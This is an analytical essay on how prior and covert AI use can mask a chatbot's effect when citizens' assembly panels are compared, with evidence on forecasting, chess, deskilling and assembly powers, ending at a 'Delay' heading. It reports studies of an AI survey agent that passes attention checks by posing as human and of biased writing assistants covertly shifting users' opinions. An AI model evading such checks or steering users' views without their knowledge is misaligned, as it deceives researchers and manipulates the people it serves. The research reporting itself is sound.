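Nobody seems to have measured how much of the evidence assemblies hear comes from AI. Academic publishing is the nearest comparison, since many expert witnesses are academics. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals’ AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, examined 5,114 journals and more than 5.2 million papers. About 70% of the journals had adopted policies on AI, most of which required authors to disclose its use. But according to Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026), only 76 of 75,000 papers published since 2023 disclosed AI writing tools, or about one in 40 of the papers that researchers suspected of using them. A city that asks doctors who testify to its assembly to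 declare any help from AI should probably expect few declarations.

AI can change the impression a witness makes even if she agrees with every word. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs giving their political opinions. An AI model then wrote another version of each paragraph, which the writer could edit. Writers edited only 23% of the AI's paragraphs, and preferred the AI's version to their own 63% of the time. About 10,000 readers rated the paragraphs on scales from 0 to 100 without knowing which ones involved AI. They rated writers who used AI as 23 points more informative, 8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions. In a further experiment, readers found AI writing more persuasive the more it distorted these impressions.

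If a disability campaigner polishes her witness statement with AI and a patient doesn't, the campaigner may seem better informed than she is. The AI-assisted and unassisted panels both read her statement, so comparing their votes would not reveal the effect of the polishing. Organisers can reduce the problem by taking evidence in person, questioning the witnesses and having a human editor write the summaries from recordings. This takes more time than collecting written statements, and it doesn't help if a witness memorises an AI's arguments.

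### Covert use during the process

Most measurements of covert AI use come from online studies, whose participants earn more per hour if they finish quickly. An early study, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023), estimated that 33–46% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, used language models when asked to summarise abstracts. Language models summarise well, so the estimate may overstate their use in other kinds of work.

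Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, gave 250 Americans a more ordinary survey, about privacy and drones, in July and August 2025. They recorded keystrokes and flagged people who both copied the survey's questions and pasted in text from elsewhere, who pasted an answer to every open question, or who admitted using AI. In the basic version of the survey, they flagged 83.7% of participants on Mechanical Turk and 8% on Prolific. Ordinary fraud may explain part of the Mechanical Turk figure, since 40.8% of participants there had closely related internet addresses. The Prolific figure is four people out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 19%.

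Other estimates differ widely, partly because researchers count different things. In a 2024 sample from Prolific, 34.3% of respondents said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions. But Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a preprint that found text a human probably didn't write in fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies. The rate on Mechanical Turk was about 16%. Prolific funded the preprint and built the detection tool, which outside researchers can't check.

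The preprint was a response to concern about AI agents that complete whole surveys by themselves. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built such an agent. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which are easy questions that catch people who aren't reading. One question told humans to type 17 and AI systems to type the first five digits of pi, and the agent typed 17 every time. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that passing one survey is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a platform that tracks its members' devices and behaviour. One of them works for Prolific, which runs such a platform, and another has advised it, but the objection is reasonable. Westwood also did not measure how often people use these agents in real surveys.

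A city that holds its assembly in person faces little risk of an AI agent posing as a member. It has more reason to worry about real members getting help from AI. Members have less incentive than survey workers to save time, because an assembly usually runs for a fixed number of hours. But they may care more about the answer, which gives them a better reason to look things up at night.

Even a low rate of covert chatbot use can affect many groups. If 8% of members consult a chatbot and the panel meets in groups of ten, the chance that a group includes at least one chatbot user is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%. That member can repeat a chatbot's argument in the discussion, and the rest of the group may find it convincing without knowing where it came from.

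### Conversation with people who use AI

Influence that passes from an AI through one person to another is hard to measure, because hardly anyone records what people say to each other at home. But recordings of podcasts show that some of the words ChatGPT uses especially often have entered unscripted speech. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) examined 824,634 conversational episodes in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, a study they have since enlarged. They estimated how often speakers would have used a word without ChatGPT by combining the records of other words whose use had followed a similar path before its release. In science and technology podcasts, 13 to 18 months after the release, the share of episodes containing "delve" was about 44% higher than this estimate. It later fell below the estimate, perhaps because people had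 learned to associate the word with AI and newer models used it less.

They also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". When the participants later described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present, they used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 of them had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

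Someone can pick up the word "delve" without changing any opinions, so these results are weak evidence about beliefs. They do show that people can pick up habits from a chatbot without noticing and repeat them when talking to others. There is less evidence that people who never use AI pick up these habits from people who do. Yakura and colleagues demonstrated this only in a computer simulation of a social network.

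### Beliefs formed before selection

The best evidence that AI can shift opinions without openly arguing comes from writing assistants. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side, and it influenced both what they wrote and the opinions they reported in a survey afterwards.

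A follow-up with 2,582 people appeared in *Science Advances* in March 2026. According to the abstract, reproduced in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, biased autocomplete suggestions again moved people's attitudes towards the AI's position. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The lead author, Sterling Williams-Ceci, says in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* that neither warning people beforehand nor debriefing them afterwards reduced the shift.

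These researchers deliberately biased their assistants, so the size of the shifts is a poor guide to the effect of ordinary assistants. The surveys also came soon after the writing, and an effect that fades within a week would matter little to an assembly that meets months later. But the results make it harder to rely on members to report their own exposure. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat (2026) interviewed 19 people about writing with AI and analysed 1,291 writing sessions. The writers did not notice the AI's influence, and felt in control because they could always edit the text.

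People also ask AI systems directly what is right. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an AI classifier to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, from one week in December 2025, for signs that users were handing over their moral judgment. Cases ranged from mild, where a user occasionally asked for the AI's opinion on a question of values, to severe, where the user systematically left such questions to the AI. Anthropic puts the rates at about one conversation in 70 for mild cases, one in 210 for moderate ones and one in 2,100 for severe ones, which together make roughly one in 50.

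The share of people who have done this could be much higher than one in 50, since people have many conversations. If each conversation had an independent 2% chance, someone who had 100 conversations would have an 87% chance of doing it at least once. The same users probably ask repeatedly, so the true share is lower, but the data don't show how much lower. ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million weekly users in 2025, so even rare habits involve many people. At a 2% rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about two million such conversations.

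These rates don't show how many people's values an AI has changed. Sharma and colleagues found no clear case of a user adopting a value judgment that wasn't authentically their own, but they could have detected one only if the user had said so in the same conversation. The rates also leave out people who asked Claude for a balanced summary of the arguments about assisted dying and changed their minds after reading it, although an organiser would want to know about them too.

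### How contamination hides an effect

Suppose the chatbot would raise support for the new law by *d* percentage points in a panel that AI had never influenced, and a share *c* of the unassisted panel already carries the same effect. Support in the unassisted panel is then higher by *cd*, so the organisers will observe a difference of:

*d* − *cd* = (1 − *c*)*d*

If *d* is 10 points and *c* is 0.4, the difference shrinks to 6 points. The number of people needed to detect a difference is inversely proportional to its square, so the organisers would need about 2.8 times as many people (1 ÷ 0.6²). If 280 people per arm were enough to detect a difference of 10 points, detecting 6 would take about 780 per arm.

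| Share of the unassisted panel that carries the effect | Observed difference if the full effect is 10 points | Sample needed, compared with no contamination |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 points | The same |
| 8% | 9.2 points | 1.2 times |
| 40% | 6 points | 2.8 times |
| 80% | 2 points | 25 times |
| 100% | 0 points | No sample is large enough |

In the last row, the comparison detects no steering, however strong it is. If a chatbot had moved the whole population by 30 points, the two panels would still agree perfectly.

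Covert use at the rate Xu and Malkin found on Prolific would do little harm by itself. But if each user persuaded two other members to adopt the chatbot's view, *c* would rise from 8% to 24%, and the difference would shrink to 7.6 points.

The share *c* counts people who carry the effect on this question, and it can be far smaller than the share who use AI. If 70% of a city's residents use chatbots but only one in ten of those users has discussed assisted dying with one, these conversations add at most 7 percentage points to *c*. On topics such as immigration or tax, which more people may have discussed with a chatbot, the contribution could be several times larger.

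The formula assumes that the panel's chatbot has no further effect on people it has already influenced. If it moved them by another 10 points, the observed difference would stay at 10. The organisers would have measured the effect of the chatbot they provided, but would still miss the 4 points that earlier use had added to both panels. Subtracting the first votes wouldn't reveal those points, because both first votes already include them.

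As long as earlier AI exposure pushed people in the same direction as the panel's chatbot, it can only shrink the difference between the assisted and unassisted panels. A clear gap is therefore still good evidence that the chatbot had an effect. A small gap is much harder to interpret, because either a weak chatbot effect or heavy earlier exposure could produce it.

### What organisers can do

No remedy blocks every route without a serious cost.

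| Remedy | Covert use | Conversation with AI users | Earlier beliefs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device ban | Blocks it during sessions | No effect | No effect | Members lose useful tools |
| Sequestration | Blocks most of it | Blocks most of it | No effect | Expensive, and many people can't take part |
| Recruiting people who rarely use AI | Reduces it | May reduce it | Reduces them | The panel no longer represents the public |
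| Recording exposure | Measures some of it | Measures very little | Measures some of them | Privacy, and unreliable answers |
| Past results from before chatbots | Avoids it | Avoids it | Avoids them | The facts and questions go out of date |

#### Requests and device bans

Organisers can start by asking members not to use AI, which takes almost no effort. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), asking workers not to use language models and making the models harder to use cut estimated use from 30% by about half. Xu and Malkin flagged none of 50 Prolific participants for AI use when they asked them to agree to answer without it, compared with four of 50 without the request. Chance could easily explain that difference.

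Technical barriers may not keep AI out, and they can also make answers worse. Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting for another group on Mechanical Turk, and estimated that at least 27.5% of participants may still have used AI. Many others gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that asked for an explanation.

In a meeting hall, organisers can collect phones at the door. But members use phones to translate unfamiliar words, check facts and, if they are hard of hearing, read live captions. The city could lend them devices that do only these things, and have a human researcher in the room to look up anything else. Without such help, the unassisted panel may be worse informed than it would have been before chatbots existed, and the phone ban will cause part of the difference between the two panels.

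#### Sequestration

Courts occasionally sequester a jury, housing the jurors together and restricting their contact with other people and the news until they reach a verdict. A city could do the same with its panel, but if the panel meets on two consecutive weekends, members would have to stay for nine days instead of attending for four. For 50 people, that is 400 nights in hotel rooms. The city would also have to sequester the chatbot panel, for another 400 nights, because otherwise the two panels would differ in isolation as well as in AI use.

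Unlike a court, a city cannot compel people to serve, and parents of young children, carers and people who run small businesses would often refuse. On assisted dying, carers' views are among those that matter most. Holding the sessions on four consecutive days would cut the stay to three nights but give members less time to think.

Sequestration also cannot change what members already believe when they arrive. Suppose the chatbot would influence 40% of the panel without sequestration, and seven-eighths of those people were influenced before selection. Perfect isolation would reduce *c* from 0.4 to 0.35 and raise the observed difference from 6 points to 6.5. The city would do better to spend the money on more members.

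#### Recruiting people who rarely use AI

Filling the unassisted panel with people who rarely use AI is a more direct way to address beliefs that AI shaped before the panel met. But these people are not representative. They may be older, have different jobs or distrust technology companies, and any of these could be associated with different views about the law.

Suppose 30% of residents rarely use AI, and 40% of them support the new law, compared with 55% of everyone else. Support among all residents is then 50.5%. If the city compares an unassisted panel of people who rarely use AI with a chatbot panel drawn from the whole population, it should expect a gap of 10.5 points before deliberation begins. Adjusting for age and education wouldn't remove all of this gap, as with people who refuse to join AI-run panels.

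The city could instead recruit such people for both panels and assign them by lottery. This makes the comparison fair, but it shows only how a chatbot affects people who don't normally use one. They may trust it less than regular users do, or be less practised at spotting its mistakes. They may also be reluctant to join. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch surveyed Germans and found that those who saw AI as risky were less willing to take part in AI-run deliberation.

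A better compromise is to recruit ordinary panels, add a few extra people who rarely use AI to each, and estimate the chatbot's effect separately for rare and regular users. If the chatbot raises support by 10 points among rare users and by 4 among regular users, earlier exposure may have hidden some of its effect on the regular users. Experience with AI may also have made regular users harder to persuade, so the organisers would still need to know what those users had previously discussed with AI.

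#### Recording exposure

Before the first session, organisers can ask every member how often they use AI and whether they have used it to think about assisted dying. With a good estimate of *c*, they can correct the observed difference by dividing it by 1 − *c*. If the observed difference is 6 points and *c* is 0.4, the full effect is 10 points. The correction also magnifies random error, so a margin of error of 4 points becomes nearly 7.

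But people may not answer accurately. All 150 of Xu and Malkin's Prolific participants denied using AI, including the few whom the researchers had flagged, even though they were told that their answer wouldn't affect their pay. Assembly members may be more candid about using AI before they were asked to avoid it, since they would have broken no rule. But people can also be influenced without realising it, as Bhat's writers and the players of the picture game were. If the members report half their true exposure, the organisers will set *c* at 0.2 and estimate the effect at 7.5 points instead of 10.

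Chat histories would be more accurate than memory, but a history that mentions assisted dying may also describe a parent's cancer or the member's own. Many people would refuse to share theirs, and those who agreed might not be typical. Organisers could let members search their own histories and report only the number of relevant conversations. That count would still miss autocomplete suggestions and any AI output a member had heard about from a friend.

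## Evidence from fields where machines matched or passed human judgment

Keeping a panel free of AI may seem a waste of money and effort if AI advisers become better judges than its members. Machines have already matched or passed people at chess, some kinds of forecasting and some medical tasks. These fields offer evidence about what unaided judgment was still useful for afterwards and whether people kept the skill.

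### Chess

In 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion. A year later Kasparov introduced advanced chess, in which players consult a chess engine during the game. The hope was that people would plan while engines calculated, and for a time this seemed to work. In "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008, teams of people and engines outperformed both the best humans and the best machines, according to *Modeling the Centaur* (2024).

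It's hard to say exactly when human help stopped improving engine play. Business Insider's *Humans Are On The Verge Of Losing One Of Their Last Big Advantages Over Computers* reports that the economist Tyler Cowen thought a person with a computer was generally better than a computer alone over a 90-minute game in 2008, but that this was becoming less true. The lead of human-computer teams may never have been large. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* uses a 2013 engine to compare 850 performances by these teams with about as many by computers from the same years. The teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that matched the engine's moves most often, but just under half of the best performances when ranked by the size of errors.

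In chess, people could still help for a while by choosing which engine to trust when two recommended different moves. A program now makes that choice, according to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024).

Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) explain in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* that a person can become a burden as the machine improves, because the person has fewer chances to correct it and no fewer chances to spoil a good choice. Suppose a player overrules the engine in ten positions picked at random. If the engine's choice is best 60% of the time, the player spoils about six good choices and can improve on about four at most. If it is best 99% of the time, the player spoils about ten and has almost nothing to improve. Ciancarini and Pareschi think people may still be useful for setting objectives, choosing tools and handling exceptions.

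People may also know things the engine doesn't but be unable to use that knowledge. *Modeling the Centaur* simulated a team of a strong engine and a program that imitates human play. The team could in principle gain a lot by switching between them at the right moments, but an expert could identify only a small fraction of those moments.

Chess without engine help has remained popular because players and spectators want to know which person plays better, which they can learn only if engines are kept out of the game.

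### Forecasting

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a contest in predicting world events, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. The winner's developer spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. But the human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, and the contest tests only forecasts over about four months.

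That spring, Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of leading bots on 99 questions. On a scale where zero means equal accuracy, the bots scored −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. Bots had scored −20.03 in the previous comparison, in 2025. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and warns that extrapolating from them becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with a fixed human baseline. The objection is fair, although Good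 Judgment sells human forecasts. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. An old deliberative poll has the same weakness as a baseline for AI-assisted reflection.

Success at ordinary forecasts also doesn't guarantee success at the ones a city most needs. A council considering assisted dying, for example, wants to know what would happen if it changed the law. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts there expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters on these questions.

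#### When a weaker forecaster still helps

A forecaster who is worse than the machine can still improve an average if the two make different mistakes. Suppose the AI's typical error is *a*, the person's is *b*, and the correlation between their errors is *r*. If neither is biased, the typical error of their average is:

½ × √(*a*² + *b*² + 2*rab*)

If an AI's estimates have an error of 10 points and a person's have an error of 15, averaging them gives an error of about 9 when the two sets of errors are unrelated, so the person helps. At a correlation of 0.25, the average has an error of 10, the same as the AI alone. At 0.5, the error is about 11, so the AI alone is more accurate.

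*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) also concludes from earlier research that a weaker forecaster with unrelated errors can add more than a stronger one who duplicates the others. Experiments on combining people and models have had mixed results, perhaps partly because their errors overlapped more in some cases than in others. Abels and Lenaerts (2025) found that mixed groups of people and language models did better than groups of either alone, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). But in a tournament on the prospects of new ventures, examined in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), combining the best human's predictions with the best model's gave worse results than using the model alone.

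The formula gives people a reason to make some forecasts without AI. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes AI as a single authoritative source that many forecasters consult privately. A person who consults it becomes more accurate, but she may also pick up its mistakes, and then she adds little to an average that already includes it. Unaided forecasters can share mistakes too. Astral Codex Ten notes that top human and AI forecasters have both repeatedly underestimated the speed of AI progress.

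Forecasts made independently of AI are also becoming rare, because top forecasters already use it for research. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, reports that AI can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. He still thinks AI's judgment is generally worse than people's, but he now thinks judgment matters less in forecasting than he once did. He argues that people often rely on judgment because a full analysis would take them too long.

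### Combining human and AI judgment

Many doctors and officials would like to combine the two kinds of judgment and get the best of both. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, tested this hope by analysing 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They distinguish two kinds of success:

- augmentation, when people with AI do better than people alone;
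- synergy, when people with AI do better than either people alone or AI alone.

On average, people working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 on a scale (Hedges' g) that divides the difference by the typical spread of scores. But they fell short of whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

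In one set of experiments, people classifying pictures of birds got 81% right alone, the AI got 73%, and together they got 90%. In the same experiments, people spotting fake hotel reviews got 55% right alone, the AI got 73%, and together they got 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) reports a trial in which 50 doctors worked through difficult cases, some of them randomly given access to GPT-4. Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those using only ordinary resources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The cases were written summaries, so the trial doesn't show that the model could have examined the patients or gathered the facts.

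The pattern has persisted with newer systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, examined 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, with almost no overlap between these and their earlier studies. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53, but in the 171 results that allowed the comparison, they fell short of whichever did better alone, people or AI, by 0.35. They did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. AI agents did nearly all the searching and extraction, and the human checks were small, so individual figures may contain errors.

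If a city finds that its chatbot-assisted panel is better informed than its unassisted panel, it has therefore found augmentation at most. The comparison doesn't show whether the members added anything to what the chatbot would have concluded alone.

### Whether people keep the skill

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight suspicious growths. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with examinations done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The 95% confidence interval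 for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The drop is worrying because these were experienced doctors, but the study was observational and had no comparison centres without AI. The patients may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for, and the centres did many more examinations in the later period, which may have left doctors tired or hurried. Even with AI, doctors in that period found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved before AI was introduced, which suggests that something besides lost skill may have changed. A trial that randomly assigned centres to adopt AI early or late would give a much clearer answer.

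The US Federal Aviation Administration requires airline pilots to practise some manoeuvres by hand in a simulator, including slow flight and flying with unreliable airspeed readings. In 2013 it also urged airlines to encourage manual flying on ordinary flights when conditions were suitable.

Practice at the controls may not preserve all of a pilot's skills, though. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying held up fairly well even if they rarely practised it, but many had trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. If deliberation is similar, assembly members who still speak and vote could lose the ability to work out an argument. But the case for compulsory practice is weaker in an assembly, because it can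 adjourn if its chatbot fails, while a pilot may have to take over within seconds.

Controlled experiments show that a tool's design matters. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) compared different kinds of help with mathematics practice among nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better in practice than students with no AI help, but 17% worse in a later exam without AI. Students with a version designed to give hints instead of answers did even better in practice, and in the exam they did about as well as those who had no AI help.

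Liu and colleagues (2026) found that people who used AI for only about ten minutes on mathematics and reading tasks did worse once they lost access to it, according to DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?*. Because the drop came so soon, they may have been making less effort rather than losing a skill. Neither experiment shows what happens to moral reasoning over several years.

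People can also improve by learning from machines. A 2023 study of the spread of chess computers, summarised in *Innovation and Entrepreneurship Research*, found that players improved by training with them, especially because human training partners were scarce. But these players didn't learn to exploit mistakes that humans typically make and the computers didn't. In a smaller experiment that Ciancarini and Pareschi describe, researchers extracted unfamiliar ideas from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four elite grandmasters, who then played better without its help.

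### Seven capacities that assemblies exercise

In a July 2026 DemocracyNext paper on deliberative muscles, Chwalisz and colleagues apply the question of skill to citizens' assemblies. They list seven capacities that an assembly exercises, each of which AI can replace or strengthen.

| Capacity | How AI could replace it | How AI could strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | Inferring a member's views from her background | Asking questions that reveal tensions in her views |
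| Reasoning | Weighing the evidence for members | Turning a dense briefing into audio or video |
| Dialogue | Writing members' contributions | Translating speech as people talk |
| Vulnerability, including tolerance of conflict | Softening harsh words or simulating the people affected | Pointing out a strong objection the group has ignored |
| Collaboration | Telling members what they collectively think | Drafting a summary for members to revise |
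| Imagination | Supplying a ready-made picture of the future | Finding precedents that members can build on |
| Facilitation | Deciding who speaks and for how long | Privately coaching a new facilitator |

Much of this is hypothesis. DemocracyNext itself describes as a hypothesis its claim that decisions are more trustworthy, rigorous and legitimate when the process exercises people's capacities. The evidence that assemblies change their members is better. Studies cited in the paper found that participants became more tolerant of other people's political views and more engaged in politics, though neither is the same as skill at reasoning.

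The evidence that AI weakens these capacities in an assembly is thinner. Some of it is facilitators' impressions, such as a loss of energy in the room when AI takes over finding themes in a discussion. The rest comes mostly from studies of individuals doing other tasks. The paper lists measuring how different designs affect members' capacities as future work. Independent tests would be especially useful because one of its co-authors also runs Dembrane, whose software the paper presents as a good example of AI support.

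Assemblies are also too rare to maintain a whole society's skills. A thousand assemblies of 100 members each would have given practice to only 100,000 people worldwide. The argument is stronger if it also covers schools, workplaces and associations, as DemocracyNext intends.

DemocracyNext raises a difficult case for its own view. A tool might produce a measurably better recommendation that members understand but couldn't have produced themselves. DemocracyNext doesn't think there is a single answer to whether members should accept such a recommendation.

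### Accuracy and endorsement

Only some questions let us measure whether one recommendation is better than another. A chess game has a result, a forecast eventually comes true or doesn't, and a laboratory can check whether a growth is an adenoma. When we can check answers this way, a weaker judge becomes less useful as a standard of accuracy. If a grandmaster and a leading engine disagree about a move, the grandmaster is probably wrong.

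There may be no agreed correct answer to how much a patient's freedom matters compared with the protection of vulnerable people. An unaided vote on that question can still be evidence of what people endorse. A panel member may be a poor judge of how a law would work and still be the best source on which of its effects she could accept.

Moral questions also involve facts and logic, which the AI may judge better. Suppose a member would support the new assisted-dying law if fewer than 1% of the patients who used it were acting under pressure from relatives. She guesses that the figure is 3%, but the best evidence puts it at 0.5%. Without help, she votes against a law she would support if she knew the facts. Another member might think that doctors may switch off a ventilator at a patient's request, that they may not give the patient a lethal drug, and that there is no moral difference between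 the two. A chatbot can show him that he can't consistently believe all three.

This reply is a strong reason not to treat the unaided vote as final, but it doesn't make the chatbot an authority on the whole question. The second member must give up one of his beliefs to be consistent, but logic doesn't determine which one. If he gives up the ban on lethal drugs, he will probably support the law. If he decides that the two acts differ, he may still oppose it. A chatbot could influence that choice without making a logical mistake.

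Organisers can partly separate the two kinds of question by asking members of both panels how they would vote and what level of pressure they would tolerate. If the chatbot panel supports the law more because its members have learned that the figure is 0.5%, experts can check the figure. If its members tolerate 5% while the unassisted panel tolerates 1%, the chatbot has probably changed how they weigh the harm. The separation is imperfect because learning what pressure from relatives is like can change how bad someone thinks it is.

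AI systems that did well on ordinary forecasts did significantly worse on conditional ones. This is a reason to doubt the argument that people can trust AIs on unfamiliar moral questions once AIs match the best human philosophers on familiar ones, because that argument assumes that skill carries over. Researchers found the weakness in forecasting by checking answers, and they can't check a verdict about what matters in the same way.

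## What power an unassisted body should have

Suppose the city has run its follow-up tests on the assisted-dying vote and still can't tell which panel judged better. The chatbot-assisted panel supported the new law 31 to 19, and the unassisted panel rejected it 28 to 22. The council could note the disagreement and pass the law anyway, let the unassisted panel's vote block it, or choose one of several options in between.

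| Power | Who moves first | What happens on disagreement | How officials could ignore it | How someone could capture it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a comparison | Both panels vote, each without knowing the other's result | The city publishes both votes and the council decides freely | Quote whichever panel agrees with them | Choose questions on which the panels will probably agree |
| Advice that requires an answer | The unassisted body makes recommendations | The council must give its reasons in public by a deadline | Give stock reasons, or adopt a weaker version | Control the topics or the witnesses |
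| Delay | The council backs a proposal and the body objects | The proposal waits for a fixed time, then the council votes again | Wait | Win over the body just before an election, when a delay can kill a bill |
| Tiebreak | Two other bodies decide separately | The unassisted body chooses between them | Make sure the other two agree | Stage a disagreement |
| Veto | The council backs a proposal | The proposal fails | Reword it and try again | Lobby or threaten the few members whose votes decide |

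Citizens' assemblies and upper chambers have used versions of some of these powers. Nobody designed the bodies described below as a check on AI. Their record is good evidence of how governments treat a body that disagrees with them, but it is not evidence of whether such a body would notice an AI adviser's mistakes.

### Publishing a comparison

Publishing both votes gives the unassisted panel no authority, so lobbyists have little reason to approach it. The panel can influence the council only by embarrassing it, and a council that wants the law can quote the chatbot panel instead. If officials see the results before they decide whether to publish, they also have a reason to hold back the awkward ones. The city should therefore commit, before either panel votes, to publishing both results.

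### Advice that requires an answer

Ostbelgien, the German-speaking region of Belgium, has written this power into law. Carnegie UK's *The Ostbelgien Model* (2026) describes the procedure. A permanent council of 24 former assembly members picks a topic and calls a new assembly, whose members are chosen by lottery. The assembly takes its recommendations to a parliamentary committee. Parliament can reject them, but it must debate them twice within a year and justify each rejection.

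Parliament adopted 41 recommendations from the first four assemblies, whole or in modified form, according to *Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact* by Mehr Demokratie, a German group that campaigns for more direct democracy. The 41 include 20 on housing and 7 of the first assembly's 14 on care.

French President Emmanuel Macron promised to send the most developed proposals of the 150-member climate convention "sans filtre" (unfiltered) to a referendum, to parliament or straight into regulations, according to Terra Nova's *Convention citoyenne pour le climat* (2020). *Deliberating on Climate Action* reports that he later committed to 146 of the convention's 149 measures. But Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025), in *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate*, found that only 20% of the recommendations had taken effect unchanged, and another 51% in modified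 form. In an article for Democracy Technologies, two consultants, Lauret and Boucher, put the share of measures taken up unchanged at 12%. Courant (2021), in *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate*, calls the convention a cautionary tale of a state making a promise it could not keep.

How influential Ireland's Constitutional Convention looks depends heavily on when its results are counted. The convention, which ran from 2012 to 2014, had 66 citizens and 33 politicians. By January 2016 the government had accepted 17% of its recommendations, rejected 17% and put off 41%, according to politicalreform.ie's *Final report card on the government's reactions to the Irish Constitutional Convention* (2016). Two and a half years later, politicalreform.ie's *What happens after a Citizens' Assembly* (2018) reported at least some progress in eight of the convention's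 ten subject areas. By June 2016, for example, parliament had carried out most of the 12 recommendations on parliamentary procedure.

An adoption rate can also overstate a body's power, because a government may adopt what it already wanted. A commenter on the 2018 article suggested that the Irish assemblies gave politicians cover for referendums they had other reasons to hold. That is hard to rule out, though Averchenkova and colleagues point out that several of the French convention's recommendations were not part of the established political debate before it met. For a body meant to check AI, the cases that matter are those where the government disagrees with it. The Irish government rejected its convention's proposals on economic, social and cultural rights outright. The French government preferred proposals for incentives over proposals for regulation.

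A government can also ignore a recommendation by adopting a weaker version of it. An Irish assembly on gender equality wanted the constitution to oblige the state to take reasonable measures to support care at home and in the wider community. The government instead asked voters to approve a clause under which the state would only "strive to support" care within families. In the 2024 referendum, 73% voted against it. Glennon (2024), in *The future for citizens' assemblies in Ireland*, warns that nobody can attribute the result to one cause, but voters never got to vote on the assembly's own proposal.

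Brussels tries to make a favourable answer more likely by having legislators help write the recommendations. Its regional parliament convenes committees of 45 citizens and 15 legislators, and six to nine months later the legislators report publicly on what happened to the recommendations, according to the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation. Wallonia, in southern Belgium, tried a similar committee with 30 citizens and 10 legislators. Lauret and Boucher say that all the legislators who took part spoke in favour of its recommendations in parliament. Their consultancy ran the committee, so they have an interest in its success, but they also concede that legislators are used to drafting amendments and may dominate the citizens.

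A committee of legislators and citizens is a poor model for an AI-free body. A legislator whose staff use a chatbot to prepare her arguments will bring those arguments into the room. Legislators can also get their way afterwards. A reporter for Internazionale, who watched a Brussels committee discuss rubbish collection in 2026, concluded that politicians could easily obstruct the process and that the citizens did not have the last word.

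### Delay

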